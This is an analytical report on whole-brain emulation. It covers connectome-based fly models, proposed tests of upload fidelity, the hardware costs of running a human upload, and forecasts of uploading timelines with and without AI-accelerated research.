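The fly body has 148 sensors that report the positions and movements of its parts. The team mixed these signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what those neurons normally detect. Activity then spread through the worm's connectome, and an artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's six legs. The team trained only this artificial network, using deep reinforcement learning, in which software tries many movements and keeps adjusting towards those that earn a reward. In this case, the software earned rewards for matching the leg movements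 of real flies.

The sphinx, which linked a worm's wiring to a fly's body through a trained network, walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in its whole body, so the worm's wiring cannot explain how flies walk. The trained network had learned to walk using whatever signals it received. Realistic behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a brain model is accurate whenever a trainable or ready-made controller sits between the brain and the muscles.

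Brunton's team did not test its claim that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, and a peer reviewer asked for that control. Two other reviewers noted that worms crawl by rhythmic wriggling, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm. The method might also fail for behaviours less repetitive than walking, such as navigating by sight. These limits don't make Eon's video more convincing, because the fly in it mostly walked and groomed.

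### Does real wiring do better than random wiring?

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, ran controls of the type the reviewer wanted, although with a fly's brain in a fly's body. Their model, FlyGM, keeps the fly's wiring fixed and trains the rest. Each neuron v has a state h_v, a list of 32 numbers, which changes at every step:

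h_v(t+1) = f( Σ_u W_vu h_u(t), η_v )

The weight W_vu is the number of excitatory synapses from neuron u to neuron v, minus the number of inhibitory ones. The sum adds up the states of all the neurons that connect to v, each multiplied by its weight. η_v is a set of trained numbers specific to neuron v that stand in for properties the map doesn't show. The function f is a small trained network that all neurons share. Other trained networks feed in sensory input and turn the output neurons' states into movements.

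The team first trained FlyGM to copy an existing walking controller, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The team trained three alternatives in the same way. One shuffled the fly's connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. Another connected the same number of neurons at random. The third was a standard artificial network with no fly wiring. The table gives the average error, in degrees, in the direction the virtual fly faced during turns at 3 centimetres per second.

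| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Gentle turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Shuffled wiring, all connections equal | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random wiring, all connections equal | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Standard network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

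The headline comparison overstates the real wiring's advantage, because the shuffled and random versions had no synapse counts or signs. Comparing them with the second row is fairer. In the sharp turn, this reduces the advantage over shuffled wiring from about 5.3 degrees to 2.6. Some advantage remains in every column, so the pattern of connections in a fly's brain seems to help control a fly's body.

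The shuffled brain and the standard network could also walk and turn. The controller used to train them all was an artificial network with no fly wiring. Someone watching the videos would struggle to tell which fly had the real connectome. Jin and colleagues also found that sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct patterns of activity with the real wiring, but not with random wiring. This is more informative than the walking, though it does not show that each neuron behaves like its counterpart in a living fly.

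### How to test the upload of an animal

One reviewer of the sphinx asked how Brunton's team could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't built it to be. A team could find out by testing its model on things that only a faithful copy should get right, and by finalizing the model before seeing the answers.

Memory is the most direct test of whether an upload copies a particular individual. Suppose a laboratory trains each of 20 flies to avoid one of two smells, chosen by coin toss. It then preserves and scans the brains, and a second team, which doesn't know which smell each fly learned to avoid, builds the uploads and offers each one both smells. If the uploads chose at random, 15 or more would avoid the same smell as their original fly only about 2 percent of the time. Failure would suggest that the scans had missed something that stores memories, or that the second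 team had modelled it wrongly.

Flies also have lasting individual quirks that they did not learn. Zanichelli and colleagues describe genetically identical flies that each prefer to turn left or right and keep that preference for days. An upload should share its original's preference and match that fly better than a model built from another fly's brain. If both models match it equally well, the copying has captured only what flies have in common.

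Testing uploads in new situations would expose models that merely reproduce their training data. Scanning kills the fly, so researchers would have to film it in many situations beforehand and withhold some of the films from the modellers. The upload's needs should also affect its behaviour. Hungry flies often choose cooler places than well-fed ones, and a virtual fly that has gone without food should do the same without a programmer adding the rule. It should also keep learning at a normal rate.

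Researchers can check whether a model works for the right reasons by silencing or activating a neuron in living flies, doing the same in the model, and comparing the results. Shiu's model did well on this type of test for feeding. The sphinx could not be tested this way because none of its neurons corresponds to a neuron in a fly.

Finally, activity inside the model should match activity inside the animal. Flies have a ring of neurons that works like a compass, with a bump of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. Preserving Hope and the Carboncopies Foundation both call for this moving bump in any supposed fly upload. The foundation would also compare activity while the fly is doing nothing in particular, when no task or ready-made movement can hide a mistake. The match need not be exact, but the model's activity should differ from the fly's no more than the fly's own activity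 varies from one occasion to another.

The memory test will probably come late, partly because tracing neurons takes so much work. At the rate of the 2026 brain-and-cord map, tracing 20 flies would take about 770 years of human work. Better tracing software would reduce this, as would mapping only the regions that store memories of smells, but a model of a few regions would not be an upload of the whole animal.

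## The computing power an upload would need

Running one human upload at normal speed would probably take 10,000 to 40,000 AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The upload would need most of those chips for their memory rather than their arithmetic. These figures assume fairly simple models of neurons. If an upload needs much more detail, the cost could be more than a thousand times higher.

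### Counting the operations

A computer runs a brain model in small steps, often a tenth of a millisecond each, so one second of brain time takes 10,000 steps. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. At 40 operations, 86 billion neurons need 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which models ion channels, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. Dividing each neuron into five compartments, at 690 operations per millisecond each, brings the total for all neurons to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

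Synapses are simpler than neurons, but there are about 2,000 times as many. Estimates start at around 100 trillion, and the calculations here use 170 trillion. One operation per synapse at every step requires 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If the model also includes how synapses weaken with use and then recover, each synapse needs about eight operations per step, which raises the total to 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Synapses then account for 98 percent of the computation in the five-compartment model.

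If an average neuron fires about once a second, nearly all of a synapse's 10,000 updates per second are wasted, because no spike has arrived. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, using a formula to work out how far the synapse has recovered since the previous spike. Each update takes more operations, perhaps 100 instead of eight, but there are far fewer updates.

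| FLOP/s for a human brain in real time | Point neurons, fixed synapses | Five compartments, synapses that tire |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3.4 × 10^15 | 3.0 × 10^17 |
| Synapses, updated at every step | 1.7 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Synapses, updated only by spikes | 1.7 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^16 |
| Total, updating at every step | 1.7 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Total, event-driven | 5 × 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^17 |

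The event-driven figure for point neurons assumes ten operations per spike at each synapse. Real savings would be smaller than the table suggests, because the program also has to track the spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the advantage shrinks in densely connected networks that fire often.

### Why published estimates differ

Most of the disagreement is about which model to run. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, for example, rises from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP/s when the model adds ion channels and divides each cell into parts. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 10^19 FLOP/s and 20,000 GPUs (parallel processors used for graphics and AI). This FLOP/s figure is about six times the point-neuron total above, and a few extra operations per synapse would explain the difference.

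The figure of 20,000 GPUs is harder to reconcile with the arithmetic, since each one would have to perform 500 trillion operations per second. The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can exceed that when multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, which is most of what AI models do. Brain models need more irregular calculations, for which the H100 peaks at about 67 trillion operations per second. Still, 20,000 is a reasonable estimate for an event-driven program, because roughly that many chips are needed to hold the data.

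The best-known low estimate, 10^15 FLOP/s, comes from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith. He estimated how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, which could work in any way at all. An upload has to reproduce one particular person's brain, which can take much more computing power than performing the same tasks. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers with a handful of operations, whereas emulating a person doing the same calculation means emulating their whole brain, including the parts that aren't involved in it.

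### Memory and the links between chips

For each synapse, a model has to store which cell it leads to, how strong it is and how far it has recovered from recent use. At 16 bytes per synapse, a whole brain takes 2.7 petabytes. For lasting learning, the model must also store data such as recent activity and calcium levels, which roughly doubles the total to 5.4 petabytes. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has about that much fast memory, so it could hold a model of one person's brain.

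Reading the data is harder than storing it. A program that read all 2.7 petabytes at every step would have to move 27 billion gigabytes per second. An H100 can read about 3,000 gigabytes per second, so the job would take nine million of them, compared with about 200,000 for the arithmetic. Event-driven updating reduces the traffic more than a thousandfold, but the synapse data it needs is scattered through memory, and chips read scattered data much more slowly.

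This imbalance has been growing for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, that compounds to 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for links.

The links are a problem because a spike is a tiny message that may have to reach thousands of processors. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a human-scale brain model on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that led the June 2026 list of the world's fastest, with 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s (Xinhua, *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture*, 2026). They measured an average message size of 357 bytes, but network links work best with messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Messages that small, sent separately, would use only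 about 4 percent of a link's capacity.

The team's solution uses the time signals take to cross a brain. A spike that isn't due to arrive for another 70 steps can wait while the program bundles it with others going the same way. The simulation ran 59 to 262 percent faster this way than with standard methods, but it still performed only about 1 percent of the arithmetic the processors could do.

### The largest runs so far

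| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Seconds of computing per second of brain time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, human brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 computers | About 32 |
| CerebroSim, human brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 computers | Not reported |

The usual figure for the Fudan model, 120 times slower than a real brain, is its worst case. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports that a second of brain time took 119 seconds to simulate when neurons fired 30 times a second on average, and 65 seconds when they fired seven times a second. More spikes mean more messages between GPUs, and Schons attributes the slowness mainly to the links that carry them.

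The speed also depended on heavy simplification. Each neuron was a single point, signals arrived without a realistic delay, nothing in the model could learn, and it advanced in steps of a full millisecond. The team fitted a smaller version, with 200 million neurons, to brain scans of one of its members, then drew the full model's synaptic strengths at random from the ranges found in the fitting. The smaller model's activity closely followed the scans when the man was at rest, with an average correlation of 0.93, but the correlation fell to 0.53 when he was rating pictures. Since each point in the scans averages over millions of neurons, even a perfect match would provide little information about individual synapses.

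The Fugaku run had far fewer neurons but much more detail. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), a Japanese university that worked on the run with the Allen Institute, describes a model of the whole mouse cortex with 86 connected regions. Each neuron is modelled as a branching tree of compartments. Simulating one second of brain time took about 32 seconds (*Simulation of How Brain Works*, 2025). Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side, told GeekWire that simulations the size of a monkey brain now seemed technically within reach, but that making them biologically realistic would take far more experimental data and modelling work.

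This run gives a rough idea of how much computing power detailed neurons would need. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate that it ran at 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. It took 32 seconds to simulate one second of mouse cortex activity, which works out to 2.3 × 10^17 operations. If the requirement grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s to run in real time, or 150 times the five-compartment total without event-driven updating. This estimate is probably too high, because about 80 percent of human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are very small.

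CerebroSim, from September 2026, has twice as many synapses as the Fudan model and includes signal delays. Its neurons are still single points. Its synapses never change, because the team judged that biologists don't yet know enough to set the rules of plasticity for a whole brain. The program saves memory by not storing the synapses. Because they are random, it can use a formula to regenerate the same connections each time a neuron fires. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 22 percent of the original in tests. A person's synapses are not random, and they change with experience, so a computer running an upload would have to store every one.

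A team in Jülich, Germany, has a similar project on the JUPITER supercomputer. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that the team has shown JUPITER can run a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. These projects show that computers can handle networks this large, but none of the human-scale simulations used a person's actual wiring or neurons that could learn.

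### The cost and speed of one upload

An event-driven, five-compartment upload that can form new memories would need about 3.4 petabytes of memory if many of its numbers were stored less precisely, which would reduce each synapse from 32 bytes to about 20. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the upload would need about 40,000 of them. If engineers could delete the weakest half of the synapses without harming the person, about 20,000 would be enough, and if they could delete the weakest three quarters, about 10,000 would be. Nobody has tested how much pruning a person would survive, and some future memories may form at the weak synapses.

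At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The hourly cost is 200 times that of a professional who charges $200 an hour.

The upload could run somewhat faster than a biological person, but not hundreds of times faster. Each of the 20,000 chips would handle 4.3 million neurons, at 345 operations per neuron per step. At an H100's peak rate for less precise numbers, about 130 trillion operations per second, updating the neurons takes 11 microseconds per step. At normal speed, each step can last 100 microseconds. At five times normal speed the limit is 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for updating synapses and passing spikes between chips. At ten times normal speed the limit is ten microseconds, which is too short to update the neurons. At 100 times normal speed it is one microsecond, and sending a message across a single link on LineShine takes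 slightly longer than that.

Even five times normal speed is optimistic. At that speed, with half the synapses deleted, the chips would have to move about 27 petabytes per second to handle spikes, nearly half of their combined maximum. Programs that read scattered data often reach only 10 to 30 percent of the maximum. That would limit the upload to between one and three times normal speed, unless engineers arranged the data so that the chips could read it in longer continuous blocks.

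Slowing an upload down would save less money than one might expect, because its synapses take up the same amount of memory at any speed. Pausing it would save almost the whole running cost, so a host short of money would have a strong reason to pause uploaded people. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing 1.7 petabytes costs about $34,000 a month, compared with $29 million to keep the upload running.

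### What would make uploads cheap

The table varies one or two assumptions at a time, keeping the price at $2 per chip per hour.

| Assumption | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five compartments, half the synapses kept | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Five compartments, all synapses kept | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Five compartments, a tenth of the synapses kept | 4,000 | $8,000 |
| Point neurons, all synapses kept at nine bytes each, no lasting learning | 19,000 | $38,000 |
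| Detail and software as in the Fugaku run | 30 million | $60 million |
| A compressed model that needs only 10^15 FLOP/s | 15 | $30 |

Simplifying the neurons helps little, because the synapses still fill the memory. Cheaper memory would help more. El Capitan has 540 times as much memory as the Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004. If memory per dollar kept growing at that pace, the cost of an upload would fall 200-fold in about 17 years, to that of the $200-an-hour professional.

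Hardware designed to emulate brains could be faster. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons in their circuits, keep memory close to the processors and compute mostly when spikes arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one system, Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 such systems to match the number of neurons in a human brain and more than 1,300 to match the number of synapses. In principle, hardware could become much more energy-efficient, since a brain runs on about 20 watts and 20,000 H100s can draw 14 million watts.

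The largest savings would come from distillation, which means training a cheaper neural network to copy the emulation. The $30 in the last row assumes that distillation could reach Carlsmith's figure and that the resulting network would fit in the memory of 15 chips, and nobody has shown either. Engineers could probably copy a few seconds of behaviour fairly easily, especially if they trained the network on the activity of each brain region as well as on what the upload said and did. Copying how someone's beliefs and attachments change over years would be much harder. Collecting training examples could mean running the full upload for years, at $350 million a year, and the person would live through those years. The distilled network might also be a simulation of the person rather than an emulation.

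Copies of an upload also couldn't share much memory, which is one way companies keep AI models cheap to run. A company can serve many users at once from a single stored copy of a model, because the model's connections don't change during a conversation. Two copies of an upload would start with identical synapses, but those synapses would change as each copy learned, so each would soon need separate storage for most of them.

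The huge, fast populations of uploads that Hanson and Karnofsky describe would therefore have to wait for much better hardware or successful compression. AI 2027, a forecasting scenario published in 2025, projected that the world would have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per upload, all of them together could run 2,000 people. At the Fugaku run's level of detail, they could run one. The first uploads would be too few and too expensive to affect wages or elections, but a breakthrough in compression could change that quickly, because the same chips could then run more than two million people.

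## When uploading could arrive, with and without faster AI-driven research

At the present pace of research, a working emulation of a human brain could arrive around the middle of this century, or several decades after that. If AI that can do nearly all research arrives within ten years, the emulation could come between the mid-2030s and the early 2040s. The most detailed recent forecast is for a generic human brain, so an upload of a particular person would probably take longer.

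### Forecasts at the present pace

One date that still circulates, 2064, comes from Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), which calculates a range of dates from thousands of random scenarios. In each scenario, emulation arrives once there is enough computing power, a scanner that can handle a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model.

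T_emulation = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For each scenario, the program picks a level of biological detail (usually near level 5 of the eleven described earlier), a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars, and a future path for computer prices. Serious work on scanning starts between 2014 and 2044 and takes about a decade. The time needed for the neuroscience varies much more. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. Among those in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, the middle half of the dates ran from 2053 to 2080, and only 2.4 percent of scenarios had emulation before 2040.

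In a fifth of the scenarios, computers never became good enough. If those count as failures, the chance of emulation reaches 50 percent only around 2070. An earlier version of the model used older data on computer prices. Its median for successful scenarios was 2059, but 51 percent of scenarios failed, so the overall chance never reached half. The most common final obstacle was neuroscience in the earlier version and computing power in the later one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, gives a 50 percent chance by 2064 without saying that this covers only successful scenarios, and credits the figure to the 2008 roadmap.

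*Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, objects that in Sandberg's model, computing costs hit a permanent floor by about 2040. The hardware estimate also counts only arithmetic, because Sandberg expected storage to stop being an obstacle many years earlier, but an upload would need most of its chips for memory. Sandberg describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses.

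The model is more useful for showing how much warning people would get. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, emulated animals will appear long before anyone can afford to emulate a human. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, when computers are already cheap enough to run many uploads at once.

Schons gives earlier dates and has newer evidence. In 2026 he estimated that an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish could arrive between 2029 and 2034, given about $100 million. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 years for the human, to the late 2090s at worst.

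The date for a mouse emulation looks tight. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring map by 2033. If mapping then takes five years, as Schons expects, the map will be ready in 2038, leaving two years to turn it into an emulation.

Schons's date for humans requires costs to fall faster than they have so far. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and costs roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, which means the cost has halved about every five years. At that rate, it would reach 50 cents per neuron, the price needed to map a human brain for $43 billion, in the mid-2060s. Human neurons are also larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish. Tracing software such as PATHFINDER could make costs fall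 faster, but Schons's date requires that faster decline to last two decades.

Two other forecasts roughly agree with his for small animals. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, thought a virtual insect was realistic within 20 years, so by 2038. The Allen Institute repeats the forecast of three to eight years for flies and zebrafish, but this adds little support because it was reporting on a project that Schons led and an Allen Institute scientist co-wrote.

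Schons's forecast is for a generic human model, not a copy of a particular person. He calls the transfer of a whole identity "yet another step up the speculation ladder" and gives no date for it. Much of the work on a generic model would also help with copying a person, including the microscopes and the general rules of plasticity. But researchers would still have to find each neuron's settings in one preserved brain, without using data from other people's brains to fill gaps. Sandberg's definition is closer to an upload, since it requires a one-to-one copy of a scanned brain. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a median date of 2125 for a human emulation, later than either forecaster's.

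### Why earlier forecasts failed

Forecasts in this field have a poor record. In 1989 Merkle expected a full map of something as large as a human brain within a few decades, and that forecast has already failed. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience that scientists could build a model of the human brain in ten years. He later helped found the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme that began in 2013 and ended without such a model in 2023, four years after his ten-year forecast ran out. The project also had other aims. One respondent quoted in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, counts its EBRAINS branch among those that "ultimately failed to deliver on their ambitious goals".

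By 2024 researchers lacked data on real neurons and their connections more than they lacked computing power, since the Fudan team could already run 86 billion simulated neurons. Schons partly avoids this mistake by basing his forecast on the cost of collecting data. But his route to large brains depends on predicting how neurons behave from their structure, which nobody has yet done for a whole brain of any size.

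Forecasters have also misjudged which tools would matter. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), which assessed whether emulation was plausible by 2063, listed the development of tiny probes for collecting neural data as one of the two most uncertain factors. Since then, much of the progress has come from slicing, swelling and tracing dead brain tissue.

"The present pace" is misleading, because these forecasts assume far more money than the field now gets. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo cited earlier, puts dedicated funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Funding at that level could cover the insect stage within a decade. A human emulation, at tens of billions of dollars, would need roughly a thousand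 times as much, and investors may not provide it until a mouse emulation works.

### Which stages AI can speed up

Better software can do little to shorten the twelve hours a gel takes to set. The table sorts the work by what limits it. The times for tissue, cells and microscopes come from the memo.

| Stage | What sets the pace | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing neurons | Proofreaders' time | Better software |
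| Fitting models, planning experiments | Researchers' time and computing | Better software and more chips |
| Swelling and staining tissue | Four to five days per block, mostly waiting | Nothing for one block, but labs can process many at once |
| Imaging | The number of microscopes | More microscopes, though factories make only a few hundred suitable ones a year |
| Learning the rules of plasticity | Neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature | Accurate simulations of synapses |
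| Animal tests | How fast animals learn and age | Fewer failed attempts |
| Checking an upload for slow changes | The speed at which the upload runs | Faster hardware |

Much of the physical work can happen in parallel, so spending more money can make it faster. To scan a human brain in a year with expansion microscopy, a laboratory would cut it into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and process around 6,500 of them at a time. Each block takes about an hour and a half of work, so the laboratory would need 1,000 to 2,000 full-time workers or the equivalent in robots. Finishing in three months would take about four times as many people and microscopes. The chemistry would still take several weeks, however many people and microscopes the laboratory had.

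Other steps have to wait for earlier results. Researchers need to know some of the rules of plasticity before they can tell whether a mouse emulation works, and they would be reckless to cut up a human brain before one does. Cutting destroys the brain, so they couldn't go back and stain it for another protein if they later found they needed to.

Testing would also be slow, because errors in plasticity could take a year of simulated time to show. At three times normal speed, which is near the top of what today's chips might allow, simulating that year would take four months. If the test failed, researchers would have to correct the model and repeat the four-month test.

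### Calculating the gain

Amdahl's law shows how the slow steps limit the total speedup. Computer scientists use this formula to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

T_AI = U + (T − U) / s

T is how long the work would take at the present pace, U is the part of that time that nobody can shorten, and s is how many times faster AI makes the rest. Suppose uploading is 25 years away at the present pace, and a fifth of that time, five years, is unavoidable waiting. A tenfold speedup would cut the other 20 years to two, for a total of seven. Even with infinitely fast AI, the total would still be five years.

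The table shows how many of the 25 years would remain under other assumptions.

| Share that nobody can compress | Rest 2 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 13.1 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 20 percent | 15.0 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| 50 percent | 18.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |

If AI cannot shorten a fifth of the time, raising the speed-up from ten times to a hundred saves less than two years. Halving that share to 10 percent saves more, even if the speed-up stays at ten. In the top row, where there is little waiting, faster AI still saves more time than reducing the waiting does.

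Better planning can also shorten the time spent waiting for experiments, because much of it consists of repeated attempts. Five years of waiting might be ten rounds of experiments that each take six months. If AI planned them well enough to need only four rounds, the waiting would fall to two years and the total to four. But if memory turned out to depend on a molecule that nobody had measured, researchers would need new stains, animal scans and tests, and each round would add at least another six months.

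The calculation also assumes that AI starts helping today. If the first five years pass at the ordinary pace and the same proportions apply to the remaining 20, the total is between 10 and 11 years.

### How much faster, according to whom

The most hopeful general case comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and once built probes for recording neurons. He argues in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could bring about the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and neuroscience in five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". By powerful AI he means millions of copies of a system that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct laboratory robots and people.

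Amodei thinks that a few discoveries, mainly new tools for measuring or altering cells, drive over half of all progress in biology, and that a lack of ingenuity holds them back more than a lack of equipment. His best evidence is that some of them came late. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Expansion microscopy, which he mentions as a similar advance, fits his argument well. It swells brain tissue with a gel that resembles the absorbent material in nappies, which had been on sale for decades before anyone reported the technique in 2015.

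He doesn't expect a century of progress in one year, because experiments and new hardware take time and need several rounds. He calls this "an unavoidable constant delay", which is the U in the formula.

Amodei considers uploading almost certainly possible in principle, but says that technical and social obstacles likely put it outside the five-to-ten-year window, even with powerful AI. This is hard to reconcile with Schons's dates. If a human emulation is about 22 years away at the present pace, 50 to 100 years' worth of progress should be more than enough to reach it. His essay doesn't explain this, but Amodei may think that uploading a particular person is over a century away at today's pace, which would be close to the neuroscientists' median. He may also think that faster discovery would not speed up the building of 16,000 microscopes or the debate over whether to allow the procedure.

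The memo predicts AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. It describes uploading as unlikely to come first. After AGI, tracing would cost almost nothing, and the physical steps would determine how long uploading takes. The memo's very optimistic estimate is about six months after AGI, which would require about $10 billion of equipment, simulations that largely work, and success at every stage on the first attempt. Its more realistic estimate is more than a year, and a cautious project might test other species, such as monkeys, before a human.

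Even with faster AI-driven research, uploading seems more likely to take several years than one. Six months would leave no time to discover that an emulated mouse slowly loses its memories, fix the cause and test again. Factories would also have to start making thousands of microscopes of a kind that doesn't yet exist. AI could redesign the microscope in a day, but suppliers would still have to make the lenses and cameras.

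Schons expects AI to help a great deal with some parts of the work but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Many steps can go only as fast as chemistry and physics allow. Much of the necessary skill isn't written down and has to be learned by doing, and preparing tissue well takes years of practice. Equipment is expensive, and there are ethical limits on work with human brains. Scientists could also find that accurate models need hundreds of molecular labels per neuron instead of a few.

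Small failure rates do compound over a long chain of steps. If a project has 24 steps and each has a 95 percent chance of working the first time, the whole run succeeds only 29 percent of the time. But AI could also help by making each step more reliable. If better planning and checking raised each step's chance to 99 percent, the whole run would succeed 79 percent of the time. Schons's argument doesn't account for these gains in reliability, which multiply along the chain, unlike gains in speed.

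In all three accounts, physical work sets a minimum time. They differ mainly in how many rounds of that work an upload would need. Nobody can know this until someone has emulated a small animal and tested its memory. The memo's author thinks AGI will probably arrive between 2031 and 2036. If it does, and uploading takes another three to seven years, the first upload would come between 2034 and 2043, roughly 5 to 15 years before Schons's date for a generic human model. The range depends at least as much on when AGI arrives as on anything about brains.

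### What AI has done for research so far

Current evidence supports the idea that physical work becomes the obstacle, but the measured gains are still far from tenfold. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of scientists with data on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. The scientists said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, which is a speed-up of about 1.2 times for someone who works 45 hours. In the example above, where a fifth of the time cannot be shortened, that speed-up would reduce 25 years to about 22.

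In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46 percent of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. About 44 percent of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said they had a bigger backlog of untested ideas. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many keen users of AI, and it measures what scientists believe rather than what they produce.

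The backlog exists because predictions about living cells have to be tested by experiment, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry and that work with animals is much harder. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls testing AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders. Brain emulation needs chemistry that labs could plausibly automate, followed by the kind of animal work that they can't.

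Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions and modelled how much more science the same budget could produce with better AI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) reports that output in computing and mathematics would rise 15 to 16 times if AI did everything except physical work. In biology, chemistry and materials science it would rise three to four times, because researchers there spend about 40 percent of their time on physical tasks. With today's AI, the model gives a multiplier of 1.41 for chemistry.

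These are estimates of output, which can grow without any single project finishing sooner. A laboratory that saves money on analysis could hire more technicians and run three projects at once, each as slow as before. Uploading is one long project, so extra technicians would help with imaging a million blocks of tissue but would not make neurons mature faster.

Scientists also do much of their work with general-purpose AI on tasks that do little to delay uploading. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. But more independent systems are spreading. Radar Digital reports that in biology and biomedicine, AI worked with a high degree of autonomy in 73 percent of sessions with Claude Science, Anthropic's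 specialized research tool, compared with 24 percent with ordinary Claude. Those sessions involved specific tasks rather than whole projects. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI sell the products they studied, so their projections deserve more caution than their counts.

In brain research, AI has helped most where good data already existed. PATHFINDER could train on reconstructions that people had already checked. In 2025 a Google system that writes and tests its own programs produced some of the best predictions of zebrafish brain activity on ZAPBench, the public benchmark described earlier. Because the recording already existed, the system could score each program immediately and try again. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that, across science, AI's clearest breakthroughs have come in fields with strong data infrastructure.

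No comparable collection exists for how human synapses change over days or weeks, and AI agents can't search for the rules of plasticity in data that nobody has gathered. An AI system in 2035 could analyse in a week what took a laboratory five years to collect. The most useful way for a funder to prepare for faster AI is therefore to produce data on how synapses change, starting with recordings, wiring and molecular measurements from the same small animals.

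### Whether to hurry

Some people want uploading to arrive early so that uploads of a few trusted people can check, advise or restrain AI systems while those systems overtake humans. An upload would start with human values, and its friends and colleagues would know its character. A more ambitious plan is to make an upload gradually more intelligent, in the hope that a superintelligence that began as a decent person would remain decent. A more modest plan is only to study uploads to learn how human values work.

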